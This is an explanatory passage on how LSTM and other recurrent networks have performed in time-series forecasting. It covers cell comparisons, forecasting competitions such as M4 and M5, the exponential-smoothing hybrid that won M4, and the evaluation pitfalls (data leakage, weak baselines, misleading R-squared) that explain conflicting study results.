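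The results on artificial series were also mixed. The LSTM best reproduced a system whose output depends on the last ten inputs and outputs. On a sum of four sine waves, which Bianchi and colleagues had chosen to test memory, the plain RNN beat both gated cells, and the echo state network did better still. The researchers concluded that the extra complexity of gates seems unnecessary for many forecasting tasks.

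One proposed explanation is that dependencies in load series fade smoothly, while those in language can last a long time and then end abruptly at the end of a sentence. Gates are useful for language because they can change the state quickly. A plain RNN changes its state more smoothly and would need many more units to do the same.

However, the experiment was not a good test of long memory. The researchers removed the daily cycle by subtracting the value from 24 hours earlier. In the Rome series, this left a clear weekly correlation at a lag of 1,008 steps, but training passed the error signal back over at most 60 steps, or ten hours. The experiment therefore could not show whether the LSTM's memory helps with weekly patterns.

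The study also gave gates little opportunity to respond to sudden events. In the phone data, the researchers kept holidays and other unusual days but did not mark them with a covariate that the gates could respond to. All the networks made their largest errors at roughly the same times, when the load changed unexpectedly.

The reported accuracy is also the best test result from ten training runs, which favours cells whose results vary a lot between runs and doesn't show how well a typical run did. The study is good evidence that plain RNNs can match gated ones when forecasting a day ahead, once the daily cycle is removed from the data, but it doesn't show that they do so as reliably.

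### Newer comparisons

Since then, few forecasting studies have changed the cell and kept everything else fixed. *SegRNN* (2023) did this with a network that reads segments of a series instead of single values. With segments of 48 values, an input of 720 values takes 15 recurrent steps. On electricity transformer data measured every 15 minutes, with a horizon of 192 steps, the GRU had lower and more stable errors than the other recurrent cells. *SegRNN* attributes this to the GRU having gates but a simpler structure than the LSTM. The comparison covers one dataset at one horizon, so it supports the GRU as a default for this network but gives little reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere.

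Shortening the sequence had a clearer effect. In a separate test on the same data, the error fell steadily as longer segments reduced the number of recurrent steps. It rose again only when a single segment covered the whole input, leaving no recurrence. These networks used GRUs, so having fewer steps helped even with a gated cell.

The gap between plain and gated cells can still be large outside forecasting. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tested whether networks could use examples in their input to infer how to answer a new case. With 17 or more examples, the plain RNN had a significantly higher squared error than the LSTM, the GRU and a standard transformer, which did not differ significantly from one another. This agrees with the older tests of long memory in that the plain RNN does worse when useful information is spread over a long input.

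### Why LSTMs replaced plain RNNs anyway

LSTMs became much more common than plain RNNs, and the balance of risks explains this better than the accuracy gains on ordinary forecasting data, which are too small to account for it. In the stacked network with the seasonality removed, the LSTM was never more than 1% worse than the plain RNN with the same optimiser, and it was up to 8.5% better. The LSTM's advantage can be far larger if a series depends on events hundreds of steps back. Forecasters usually don't know in advance whether it does, so the LSTM is the safer choice.

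Gates add a moderate amount of computation. By the operation counts in *Poolformer* (2025), an LSTM layer needs about 2.7 times as many matrix operations as a plain recurrent layer with the same number of channels, and a GRU layer needs twice as many. The LSTM ratio is below four because the plain layer's count includes a separate output matrix. The extra computation is often manageable for the small networks that forecasters typically use, and they can reduce the number of units to compensate.

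Changing the code is even easier, because in Keras, a widely used programming library, one can simply replace the plain recurrent layer with an LSTM layer (*Applied Machine Learning Methods with Long-Short Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2025). The LSTM's success in speech and language also gave forecasters a reason to try it before there was much evidence from their own field. Using LSTMs has since become a convention, and *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026) calls them a standard choice for forecasting complex dynamical systems.

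Plain RNNs are still a sensible choice when the required memory is known to be short. *Low-Complexity Recurrent Neural Network Detector for Faster-than-Nyquist Signaling* (2026) uses one to recover symbols that overlap because the transmitter sends them very close together. Each symbol interferes with only a few neighbours, so gates would add weights and computation to provide long memory that the task doesn't need.

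## How have LSTMs done in forecasting competitions?

Researchers who publish a new forecasting method usually choose the data, the benchmarks and how carefully to tune each competing method. In a competition, the organisers hold back the latest values of every series and score all entrants' forecasts of them by the same rule. This makes competitions a useful check on claims for LSTMs, although winning entries usually combine several techniques, and it is hard to tell which one produced the win.

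### Neural networks before 2016

The best-known contests are the M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis. They grew out of a 1979 study. In that study, according to *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020), simple methods were at least as accurate as statistically sophisticated ones. For M3, whose results appeared in 2000, the organisers made a particular effort to include neural-network researchers, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The contest used 3,003 time series and led to much the same conclusions as its predecessors.

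Slawek Smyl, a data scientist who later won two contests with LSTMs, lists some of the M3 scores in a 2017 presentation, *Ensemble of Specialized Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*. On the 645 yearly series, the automatic neural network entered in M3 had an sMAPE of 18.57%, compared with 17.37% for ETS, 17.12% for ARIMA, and 16.42% for the best M3 entry. Each of these series has 14 to 40 values, far too few to fit a network to one series alone.

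The organisers of the NN3 competition specifically invited neural networks and related methods, and received 59 submissions. Crone, Hibon and colleagues (2011) report in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* that only one neural network had a lower sMAPE than exponential smoothing with a damped trend, and that a new statistical method beat every other entry and benchmark. But a method using echo state networks, which are recurrent, was the most accurate on short seasonal series, the hardest part of the data.

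The follow-up contest, NN5, used the cash withdrawals on which Hewamalage and colleagues later found no recurrent network significantly better than ETS.

### CIF 2016: an LSTM wins on 72 series

The CIF 2016 competition had 72 monthly series of at most 108 values. Twenty-four of the series were indicators used in bank risk analysis, and the organisers generated the other 48 artificially. Sixteen participants submitted 19 entries, eight of them based on neural networks. Smyl, then at Microsoft, took first and second place.

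*Cognitive Toolkit Helps Win 2016 CIF International Time Series Competition* (Smyl, 2016) describes the winning entry, a single LSTM layer followed by a linear layer, trained on all the series together. The data preparation was essentially the STL-based procedure that Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl published a year later. The network forecast all 12 months at once, because predicting one month at a time and feeding each prediction back in had made the forecasts unstable. Training took a few minutes on a PC with one graphics processor.

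The LSTM's advantage varied with the type of series. The best statistical method came sixth on the bank series, but bagged ETS won on the artificial ones. Bagged ETS fits exponential smoothing to many resampled versions of a series and averages the forecasts. Smyl suggests the results differed because statistical methods usually assume normally distributed noise, while real series have more outliers. This is a plausible guess, but 24 real series are too few to confirm it.

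Despite the win, LSTMs were slightly less accurate than simpler statistical methods in Smyl's own tests on the 1,428 monthly M3 series. An average of seven LSTM networks, each specialising in part of the collection, had an sMAPE of 13.99%, compared with 13.91% for a plain average of ARIMA and ETS and 13.89% for Theta, the simple statistical method that had done best in M3. The comparison slightly favoured the networks, because Smyl stopped training them when the error on the test months began to rise.

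On the yearly series, the LSTM did better the more of the work exponential smoothing did for it:

| Method on yearly M3 series | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with minimal preparation | 16.40 | 2.88 |
| LSTM with ETS used in the preparation | 15.94 | 2.73 |
| LSTM with Smyl's smoothing model used in the preparation | 15.46 | 2.65 |
| Smyl's smoothing model alone | 15.23 | 2.50 |

The smoothing model in the last two rows extends ETS with a more flexible trend and allows for outliers. On its own, it was more accurate than any of the LSTMs. Smyl then put the smoothing equations inside the network.

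### Wikipedia page views

The data science platform Kaggle ran a much larger contest in 2017. Entrants had to forecast daily views for about 145,000 combinations of a Wikipedia page and a type of traffic, 12 to 42 days ahead. Arthur Suilin won with a set of global GRU networks. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) calculates that the winning entry's error was 27% below that of the naive forecast, and the 50th-place entry's error was 18% below.

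Suilin gave the winning recurrent networks the views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier as lagged inputs, so they didn't have to carry that information in their internal state. They also received each series' autocorrelation at 90 and 365 days, the day of the week, the country and the median number of views, which restored the information about size that scaling had removed. To reduce random variation, Suilin trained from three random seeds, averaged forecasts from several points in each training run, and used moving averages of the weights. An automatic search over the settings found several models with similar accuracy, so the choice of settings mattered little.

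Neural networks took six of the top eight places, but not all of them were recurrent. Other leading entrants got similar results with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter along the whole series, or with ordinary feed-forward networks. The contest is therefore better evidence for training neural networks on a very large collection of series than for recurrence. The eighth-place entry was simpler. It used Kalman filters for regular series and medians of recent values for noisy ones, and was about 6% behind the winner.

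Recurrent networks did less well in Kaggle's 2018 contest on restaurant visits, which had only 821 series. Entries with recurrent or convolutional networks came 21st, 23rd and 25th, about 2% behind the winning combination of boosted trees and feed-forward networks. Bojer and Meldgaard suspect the smaller dataset was the reason.

### M4: 100,000 series without dates

M4, held in 2018, had 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly series, mostly from business and economics, plus 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly ones. Entrants had to forecast six years ahead for yearly series, 18 months for monthly series and 48 hours for hourly series. The organisers gave them the broad field each series came from, but no dates or covariates. Entrants therefore could not mark which values in a monthly series were for December when training a global network.

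The official score was the average of an entry's sMAPE and MASE, each divided by the same measure for a benchmark called Naive 2. Naive 2 applies the naive forecast to seasonally adjusted data, then restores the seasonality. A harder benchmark, Comb, averages three exponential smoothing forecasts: one with no trend, one with a linear trend and one with a trend that gradually flattens.

*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first account, reports that all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than Comb and only one beat Naive 2. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The winner, however, was Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and LSTMs, usually called ES-RNN. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) lists ES-RNN's margin over Comb as 9.4% in sMAPE and 8.6% in the official score,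 compared with 6.6% and 6.7% for the runner-up.

*Fast ES-RNN* (2019), a reimplementation of the winning method, gives the sMAPE for the three largest groups of series.

| Series | Comb | Smyl's hybrid | Runner-up | Hybrid's improvement on Comb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14.85 | 13.18 | 13.53 | 11.3% |
| Quarterly | 10.18 | 9.68 | 9.73 | 4.9% |
| Monthly | 13.43 | 12.13 | 12.64 | 9.7% |

The hybrid and the runner-up performed almost equally well on quarterly data. Smyl acknowledges that the hybrid was weak on daily and weekly series, which were too few to affect the overall result much.

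### Smoothing equations inside the network

*M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018), an article written for Uber when Smyl worked there, explains the problem that the hybrid was meant to solve. A network trained on many series tends to give an averaged response that doesn't fit any one series closely enough. The hybrid therefore has some parameters specific to each series and others that all the series share.

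The individual part is a version of Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, a standard method for seasonal data. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives these updates for the level $l_t$ and the seasonal factor $s_t$ of a series with season length $m$:

$$l_t = a\,\frac{x_t}{s_t} + (1-a)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+m} = b\,\frac{x_t}{l_t} + (1-b)\,s_t.$$

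Each series has its own smoothing coefficients $a$ and $b$, between 0 and 1, and its own starting values for the seasonal factors. A monthly series therefore has 14 parameters of its own, and the 48,000 monthly series together have 672,000. Yearly series have no seasonal factors, while hourly series have two sets, one for the daily cycle and one for the weekly cycle. Standard Holt-Winters also has a linear trend, but Smyl left it out so that the network could supply a trend of any shape.

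An invented monthly series has $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.1$, a previous level of 990 and a December factor of 1.25. December sales are 1,300, which is 1,040 after dividing by the factor, so the new level is 0.2 × 1,040 + 0.8 × 990 = 1,000. Sales were 1.3 times this new level, so the factor for next December becomes 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.255.

The program then prepares a window of recent values for the network. It divides each value by its seasonal factor and by the last level in the window, then takes the logarithm. December's sales become log(1,300/(1.25 × 1,000)) = 0.039. The logarithm limits the influence of outliers. The network also receives the field of the series, such as finance or demography.

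If $y_k$ is the network's output for $k$ steps ahead, the forecast is

$$\hat{x}_{T+k} = e^{\,y_k}\; l_T\; s_{T+k}.$$

If the current level is 1,000, the network's output for July is 0.05, and the July factor is 0.9, the forecast is 1.051 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 946. The network supplies only the growth relative to the current level, while the smoothing equations supply the level and the seasonal pattern.

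So far, this resembles the preparation with STL, but STL removes the seasonality once, before training, without regard to whether the result helps the network to forecast. Its estimates are also probably worst near the end of the series, where they matter most. In the hybrid, the gradient of the forecast error passes back through the network and then the smoothing equations, so each training step can adjust both the shared weights and the series' own $a$, $b$ and starting factors. Because these parameters change, the program recalculates every level and seasonal factor in each pass through the data.

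After the contest, Smyl found that the smoothing coefficients were still changing when training ended. Tripling their learning rate made them settle and raised accuracy on the daily and weekly data to the level of the best benchmarks. The coefficients probably changed slowly because each is learned from only one series, while the shared weights are learned from all of them.

### Dilated LSTMs

The shared part is a stack of dilated LSTM layers. In a layer with dilation $k$, the recurrent input comes from $k$ steps earlier instead of the previous step. Smyl used dilations of 1, 3, 6 and 12 for monthly data and 1, 4, 24 and 168 for hourly data. In the hourly network's last layer, information from a week earlier arrives in one recurrent step instead of the 168 an ordinary layer would need. A dilated connection replaces the usual one, so it adds no weights, unlike the skip connections described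 earlier for vanishing gradients.

For yearly and weekly data, Smyl added an attention mechanism, which replaces the single delayed state with a weighted average of several past states. A small network calculates the weights at each step. The weekly model could use the past 52 states.

The layers were small, with 30 to 50 units, and larger ones did not improve accuracy. Smyl chose the designs by testing them on the last part of the known data and thinks they were probably overfitted to those tests. Smyl believes a more standard set of dilations would almost certainly have worked well for the monthly series too.

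### Loss, smoothness and averaging

Training on logarithms made the forecasts too high on average. Smyl corrected this with the quantile loss, aiming for a quantile of 0.45 to 0.49 instead of the median. M4 also required 95% prediction intervals, so Smyl trained separate models for these on nearly the same formula that the organisers used for scoring. The resulting intervals were the most accurate in the contest.

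A further term in the loss penalised sudden changes in the growth of the level. A level that rises by a steady 1% a month adds nothing to this penalty, but one that jumps up and down with the seasons adds a lot. With a smooth level, the seasonal factors have to capture the seasonality, which leaves the network to model mainly the trend. Smyl considers it conceivable that the hybrid would not have won without this penalty.

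Smyl trained each model six to nine times from different random weights, then averaged the forecasts from the last four or five training passes of each run to produce the final forecast. For a monthly series, this meant averaging roughly 24 to 45 forecasts. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly data, Smyl also trained five models at once in each run, repeatedly reassigned each series to the models that had fitted it best, usually the best four, and averaged those models' forecasts. In Smyl's earlier tests on M3 monthly data, this specialisation reduced the error by around 3%, but the gain varied with the data and the models.

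This took a lot of computing, and the original program processed one series at a time on ordinary processors. *Fast ES-RNN* trained up to 322 times faster by processing many series together on a graphics processor. Its accuracy figures are not comparable with the M4 results because it left out the shorter series.

### What did the M4 win prove about LSTMs?

Smyl reports that similar networks without dilation did slightly worse, and that replacing the recurrent layers with non-recurrent ones would have reduced accuracy more. The article gives no figures for either claim. The second is also hard to assess because Smyl doesn't say which non-recurrent alternative would have been used or how much it would have been tuned.

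Training an LSTM on many series was not enough to win by itself. On the monthly series, the best global LSTM that Hewamalage and colleagues trained had an sMAPE of 13.39%, about level with ETS, while Smyl's hybrid reached 12.13%. Both approaches used gated cells, learning across series and averaging. The hybrid added smoothing parameters for each series, dilation, the smoothness penalty and more elaborate averaging. The comparison can't separate the effects of these additions, but it makes it unlikely that the LSTM cell was decisive.

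The hybrid's largest improvement on Comb was for yearly series, which have no seasonal factors, so part of its success must have come from something other than its treatment of seasonality. For these series, the smoothing equations provided only a level, and the network had to forecast the trend. Exponential smoothing fitted to 20 yearly values has little information about how trends usually continue, but a network trained on 23,000 series can learn, for example, how often fast growth slows down.

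Methods without recurrence also did well. Montero-Manso and colleagues, who came second, used boosted trees trained across series to weight several standard forecasts for each series. Petropoulos and Svetunkov, who came sixth, took the median of four statistical forecasts, with no learning across series. Their method beat Comb by 5.6% on the official score, nearly two thirds of the hybrid's margin, so careful averaging of simple forecasts helped a lot in this contest.

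In *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM and Exponential Smoothing Model*, Dudek, Pełka and Smyl apply Smyl's M4 mixture of smoothing, dilated LSTMs and averaging to electricity load.

### N-BEATS: a better score without recurrence

In 2019, Boris Oreshkin and colleagues published N-BEATS, a feed-forward network with no recurrent state and no separate parameters for each series. It improved on Smyl's M4 score by about 3%.

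N-BEATS is a long chain of blocks, each made of ordinary fully connected layers. Each block takes a window of past values and outputs a contribution to the forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the window it has explained. The next block receives only what remains after subtracting this reconstruction. If an early block captures the trend, later blocks can model the seasonal pattern. The final forecast is the sum of all the contributions. Like Smyl's hybrid, N-BEATS learns from many series and averages the forecasts of many networks.

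Oreshkin and colleagues had an advantage over the contest's entrants because the M4 test values were public by the time they published. Their 3% lead is therefore modest evidence that N-BEATS is the better forecaster, but much stronger evidence that recurrence was not necessary for this level of accuracy. It also undermines the conclusion many readers drew from the failure of the six machine-learning entries, that a neural network needs a built-in statistical model to compete on short business series.

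### M5: boosted trees and 43 LSTM networks

M5, held on Kaggle in 2020, was very different from M4. Entrants had to forecast 28 days of daily sales for 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores, a total of 30,490 combinations of product and store. Many products sold nothing on most days. The series covered the same dates and were closely related, and entrants also knew the prices, the special events and the days on which customers could use food benefits. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark, an automatic form of exponential smoothing.

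Most of the leading teams used LightGBM, a program for fitting boosted regression trees. A regression tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or the price is below three dollars. It predicts the same value for all examples that end up in the same group. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones have left:

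$$F_j(z) = F_{j-1}(z) + \eta\, f_j(z).$$

Here $z$ holds the inputs for one example, $f_j$ is the new tree, and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Suppose a product sells 10 units on Saturdays and 3 on each other day of the week. The first prediction is the average, 4, so the errors are +6 on Saturdays and −1 on other days. With $\eta = 0.1$, a tree that separates Saturdays from other days moves the predictions to 4.6 and 3.9. After 50 such trees, the Saturday prediction is 9.97.

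Boosted trees have no state, so the forecaster has to supply the past as inputs, usually as lagged sales and averages over recent weeks. They also can't extrapolate a trend, because their predictions come from values in the training data. But they accept both numbers and categories, need no scaling, train quickly and have few settings to tune. A team could therefore try many sets of inputs in the time it takes to train a few LSTMs. Bojer and Meldgaard had already noted that boosted trees and neural networks do well on sparse sales data with informative covariates, the type of data M5 used.

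LightGBM's popularity on Kaggle probably also contributed to its success in M5. It had been part of the winning entries in earlier sales and restaurant contests, and M5 participants shared code for it publicly. When most strong teams use one method, most of the top places will go to it even if an alternative is nearly as accurate.

The score divided the squared error of each series by that of a naive forecast on the training data, took the square root, and weighted the series by their value in dollars. It covered 12 levels of aggregation, from total sales down to one product in one store. Each level counted equally, so the single series of total sales had as much influence as all 30,490 product-store series together. The table shows the top five entries overall and at three of the levels; lower scores are better.

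| Place | Method | Overall | Total sales | Product, all stores | Product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LightGBM | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.966 | 0.884 |
| 2 | LightGBM, adjusted with N-BEATS | 0.528 | 0.186 | 1.023 | 0.907 |
| 3 | LSTM networks | 0.536 | 0.236 | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| 4 | LightGBM | 0.536 | 0.254 | 0.963 | 0.886 |
| 5 | LightGBM | 0.536 | 0.213 | 0.995 | 0.897 |

The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate with little forecasting experience. Im trained 220 LightGBM models on different parts of the data and averaged six of them for each series. Half the models were recursive. These were more accurate on average in Im's tests but less stable, so Im combined them with non-recursive ones. Matthias Anderer, in second place, used N-BEATS to forecast sales at the five highest levels and scaled the LightGBM forecasts to match, which made up for LightGBM's weakness at forecasting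 trends.

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third with an equal-weighted average of 43 networks, each with several LSTM layers. The 43 networks came from 12 models saved at different points in training. They forecast recursively, as DeepAR does, and used about 100 inputs similar to the winner's, including prices and events. To address exposure bias, Jeon and Seong fed the networks sampled predictions instead of the true past values during training. They chose among the saved versions by testing on the last 14 periods of 28 days, whereas the winner used the last four.

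Their overall score was 3% worse than the winner's and 20% better than the benchmark's. The gap to the winner came from the upper levels. For individual products, both nationally and by state, the LSTM entry had the lowest error of the top 50 teams, and for products in single stores it tied for the lowest error to three decimal places. By average rank across all 42,840 series, it placed sixth among those teams, ahead of the winner in 13th. The LSTM forecasts would have been slightly more useful than the winner's to a shop that orders stock product by product. However, every team's gains were small for products in single stores. Croston's method, a long-established form of exponential smoothing for products that sell irregularly, scored 0.926 at that level, only about 6% worse than the LSTM networks.

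These comparisons rest on one period of 28 days. The organisers obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods, so there may have been other recurrent entries, successful or not. Still, the result shows that LSTMs could compete with boosted trees on retail data in 2020, though the LSTM method was much less convenient.

The next contest, M6, ran from 2022 to 2023 and covered the returns on 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds. Entrants forecast the probability that each asset would rank in the top fifth, the next fifth and so on. Even the best entries were only slightly more accurate than giving every fifth the same probability. Because the returns were so hard to predict, M6 offers no clear evidence for or against recurrent networks.

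## Why do studies disagree on whether LSTMs beat statistical methods?

Two studies from March 2018 reached opposite conclusions about LSTMs. *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series* (Siami Namin and Siami Namin, 2018) reported that an LSTM's errors were 84 to 87% lower than ARIMA's. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reported that an LSTM was less accurate than all eight statistical methods tested, including Naive 2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The studies used different data, but differences in how they trained and tested the networks explain more of the disagreement.

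### An 85% lower error on 12 series

Siami Namin and Siami Namin used six stock market series and six economic ones. The stock series were monthly values of the Nikkei 225, Nasdaq, Hang Seng, S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices, plus weekly values of the Dow Jones. The economic series included US consumer prices, the dollar's exchange rate and the money stock. Both models trained on the first 70% of each series and forecast the rest one step at a time, receiving each true value before they forecast the next.

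The ARIMA model predicted each change from the previous five changes and used the same settings for every series. The LSTM had four units and trained for one pass through the data, always from the same random seed. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) for some of the series.

| Series | ARIMA | LSTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng | 1,307 | 142 | 89% |
| S&P 500 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 86% |
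| Money stock | 30.2 | 3.2 | 90% |
| Dollar exchange rate | 1.29 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Housing prices | 0.52 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Medical care prices | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1% |

The reported 84% reduction in error on the economic series comes from averaging errors in different units. The money stock, measured in billions of dollars, accounts for 84% of ARIMA's total error, so it largely determines the result. The six percentage reductions average only 47%.

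The stock market results are implausibly good. Monthly changes in a stock index are close to unpredictable, so ARIMA's error of 55.3 should be about the same as the naive forecast's. If it was, the LSTM, with an error of 7.8, predicted 98% of the variance in the S&P 500's monthly changes.

A poor choice of ARIMA model can't explain the gap either. If the changes are unpredictable, estimating five unnecessary coefficients from several hundred months of data raises the RMSE by only about 1%. The test loop in the published pseudocode gives the network a test value as input and then compares the forecast with that same value, which could also explain the gap. But the pseudocode leaves out some steps, including the data transformation, so the actual program may have been correct.

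Siami Namin and Siami Namin also found that accuracy did not improve when they increased training passes from 1 to 100. This is another reason for doubt, because training usually takes many passes. A naive forecast would have shown how much of the LSTM's apparent advantage was real.

### A separate small LSTM for each of 1,045 series

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos began their study after reading a 2017 article whose stock market forecasts seemed extremely accurate for series so close to random walks. They asked its authors for the information they needed to replicate it but got no reply.

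They then compared eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on the 1,045 longest monthly series of the M3 competition, holding back the last 18 months of each. The table gives results for forecasts one month ahead. The training error is a squared error relative to the level of the series.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.12% | 0.47 | 2.30% |
| ARIMA | 7.19% | 0.47 | 2.59% |
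| Bayesian neural network | 8.17% | 0.53 | 2.11% |
| Feed-forward network | 8.39% | 0.55 | 2.11% |
| Naive 2 | 8.58% | 0.56 | 3.66% |
| Plain RNN | 9.48% | 0.54 | 1.98% |
| LSTM | 11.67% | 0.72 | 1.84% |

Of these seven methods, the LSTM fitted the training data best and forecast worst, which is a typical sign of overfitting. The researchers trained a separate network for each series. With three inputs and six units, each LSTM had roughly 200 to 250 weights, depending on how the inputs were fed in, but no series had more than 126 training values. Training always ran for 500 passes, with no rule for stopping earlier.

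The data preparation may also have hurt the LSTM. The researchers chose this preparation because it gave the feed-forward network the lowest MASE on the test months, then used it for all the machine-learning methods. It included removing the trend, which raised the feed-forward network's sMAPE from 7.96% to 8.39%. They also chose the LSTM's size using a small sample of series to save computing time.

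The study by Makridakis and colleagues is therefore good evidence against fitting a separate LSTM to each short series. It provides little evidence about global LSTMs, such as the one Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara trained on all the monthly M3 series, which came close to ETS in accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues also left the LSTM out of their test of forecasts up to 18 months ahead, which included only the two best machine-learning methods. They acknowledged that longer series or nonlinear patterns might change the result.

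### How a copy of yesterday's price gets an R-squared of 0.98

One-step forecasts of stock prices can look excellent even when the model has learned nothing. Suppose a share price rises or falls by 1 each day on the toss of a coin. The best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price, which is always wrong by 1.

R-squared, a common measure of fit, equals one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the test values around their own mean. For a random walk of $n$ days with daily changes of variance 1, that variance is on average

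$$\frac{n^2-1}{6n}.$$

If a stock price follows a random walk, its expected variance over a trading year of 250 days is 41.7 times the variance of its daily changes. With this variance, forecasting each day's price by copying the last one gives an R-squared of 1 − 1/41.7 = 0.976.

Suppose an LSTM predicts the last price plus a small change that has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is unrelated to the next coin toss. Its mean squared error is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04.

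| Forecast | RMSE | R-squared of prices | R-squared of daily changes | Skill over naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of the test year | 6.45 | 0 | – | −545% |
| Copy of the last price | 1.00 | 0.976 | 0 | 0% |
| LSTM | 1.02 | 0.975 | −0.04 | −2% |

The LSTM has an R-squared of almost 0.98, but it is slightly worse than the naive forecast. R-squared is high because it compares the forecasts with the average price of the test year, a very weak baseline. A longer test period raises it further. Over 2,500 days, the naive forecast's R-squared would typically be 0.998, even though its daily error would still be 1. Computing R-squared on the daily changes shows that neither forecast has any skill.

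A plot can be just as misleading. Hewamalage and colleagues point out in their guide to forecast evaluation that a forecast that copies the last observed value has the same shape as the true series, shifted one step to the right. Viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the forecast error is the vertical gap. The researchers say that wind speed, wind power and stock prices often behave almost like random walks.

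The weakness is easier to see at a longer horizon. Twenty days ahead, the copy is still the best possible forecast, but it is clearly inaccurate, with an RMSE of 4.5 and an R-squared of about 0.52.

### When information from the test period leaks into training

Some false wins occur because the model receives information that a forecaster would not have had. Scaling is the simplest case. If sales were between 100 and 200 in the training years and reached 400 in the test year, scaling the whole series to the range from 0 to 1 puts all the training values below 0.34 and keeps the test values within the range that the network can output. A forecaster could not have scaled the data this way without knowing the test-year maximum in advance.

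Decomposition can leak much more information about the future. Many forecasters split a series into slow and fast components and train an LSTM on each. Suppose the slow component is a centred average of three values, and monthly sales are 100, 102 and 110. The average for the second month is 104. A model given the first two sales figures and this average can calculate the third exactly: 3 × 104 − 100 − 102 = 110.

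*Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that most studies of hybrid models that combine decomposition with deep learning decompose the whole series before splitting off the test data. The accuracy they report is therefore probably overstated. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) describes the same problem with rainfall data, where adding a single year changed the components for all the earlier years. One remedy is to repeat the decomposition at every forecast origin using only the data available by then, as *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) does.

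Cutting a series into windows before splitting it can also leak information. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured this effect with an LSTM on only one series, 1,462 days of temperature data. When the training data came before the test data, the leak usually lowered the RMSE by less than 5%. With ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the series serves once as test data, the leak lowered it by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30. This effect is surprisingly large, because windows overlap only where training and test data meet, and other differences between the two sets of windows may have contributed.

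Global models can leak information between series. In M3 and M4, the series end at different dates, so one series' training data can cover a recession that falls in another's test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with pretrained models when their training collection contains the test data.

### Weak competitors and lucky runs

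An LSTM's error means little without a baseline. In the M3 study, the LSTM had an sMAPE of 11.67%, while Naive 2 had 8.58% on the same data. Readers of a paper that reported only the LSTM's error might think it was respectable.

Beating a statistical model that has the wrong settings is weak evidence that an LSTM is better. For example, if sales jump by 30% every December, an ARIMA model that uses only the last five monthly changes has no information about the previous December's jump. An LSTM with a 12-month window could easily beat it, but so could the seasonal naive forecast. The choice of training loss can also favour one method. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score all methods by absolute error but train only their own method to minimise it.

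Poor implementation can hurt machine-learning methods too. *Forecasting with sktime* (Löning and Király, 2020) re-ran the benchmark methods of the M4 competition. The statistical results barely changed, but the machine-learning results improved greatly.

Studies can also disagree by chance, since two equally accurate methods each have a 50% chance of winning on a single series. Using several series helps less if they move together, as stock indices do. Siami Namin and Siami Namin even counted the Dow Jones twice, in monthly and weekly data. Testing only one period is also risky, since results from the Christmas season may not apply in spring.

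The random seed can also change the ranking. In one of Albelali and Ahmed's experiments, ten runs of an LSTM with the same settings had RMSEs between 1.77 and 1.99. A statistical method with an RMSE of 1.85 would rank below the best of those runs but above the worst.

Choosing the best method after seeing the test results makes a group of methods look more accurate than it is. *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting* (Riba, Malan and Mudimu, 2023) compared five machine-learning methods, none of them an LSTM, with five statistical ones on 300 M4 series. For each series, it represented each group by its method with the lowest test error. The machine-learning group had an average sMAPE of 6.88%, compared with 8.21% for the statistical group. Without this selection for each series, the best single machine-learning method had an sMAPE of 8.99%, and ARIMA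 had 9.81%.

### Does the ranking change with longer series?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares replied to the M3 study in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019). They used 90 series of 1,000 observations each, about seven times as long as the longest M3 series. Statistical methods were ahead only when there was very little training data, and machine-learning methods improved relative to them as the training sample grew.

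None of the methods they tested was a neural network, so this is only indirect evidence about LSTMs. An LSTM has more weights than many simpler machine-learning models and may need even longer series. Löning and Király found a similar pattern on M4's hourly series, which have at least 700 values each. Simple machine-learning models, each trained on one series, beat the statistical methods on these series and came close to the competition's winner.

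### Global networks and the forecast horizon

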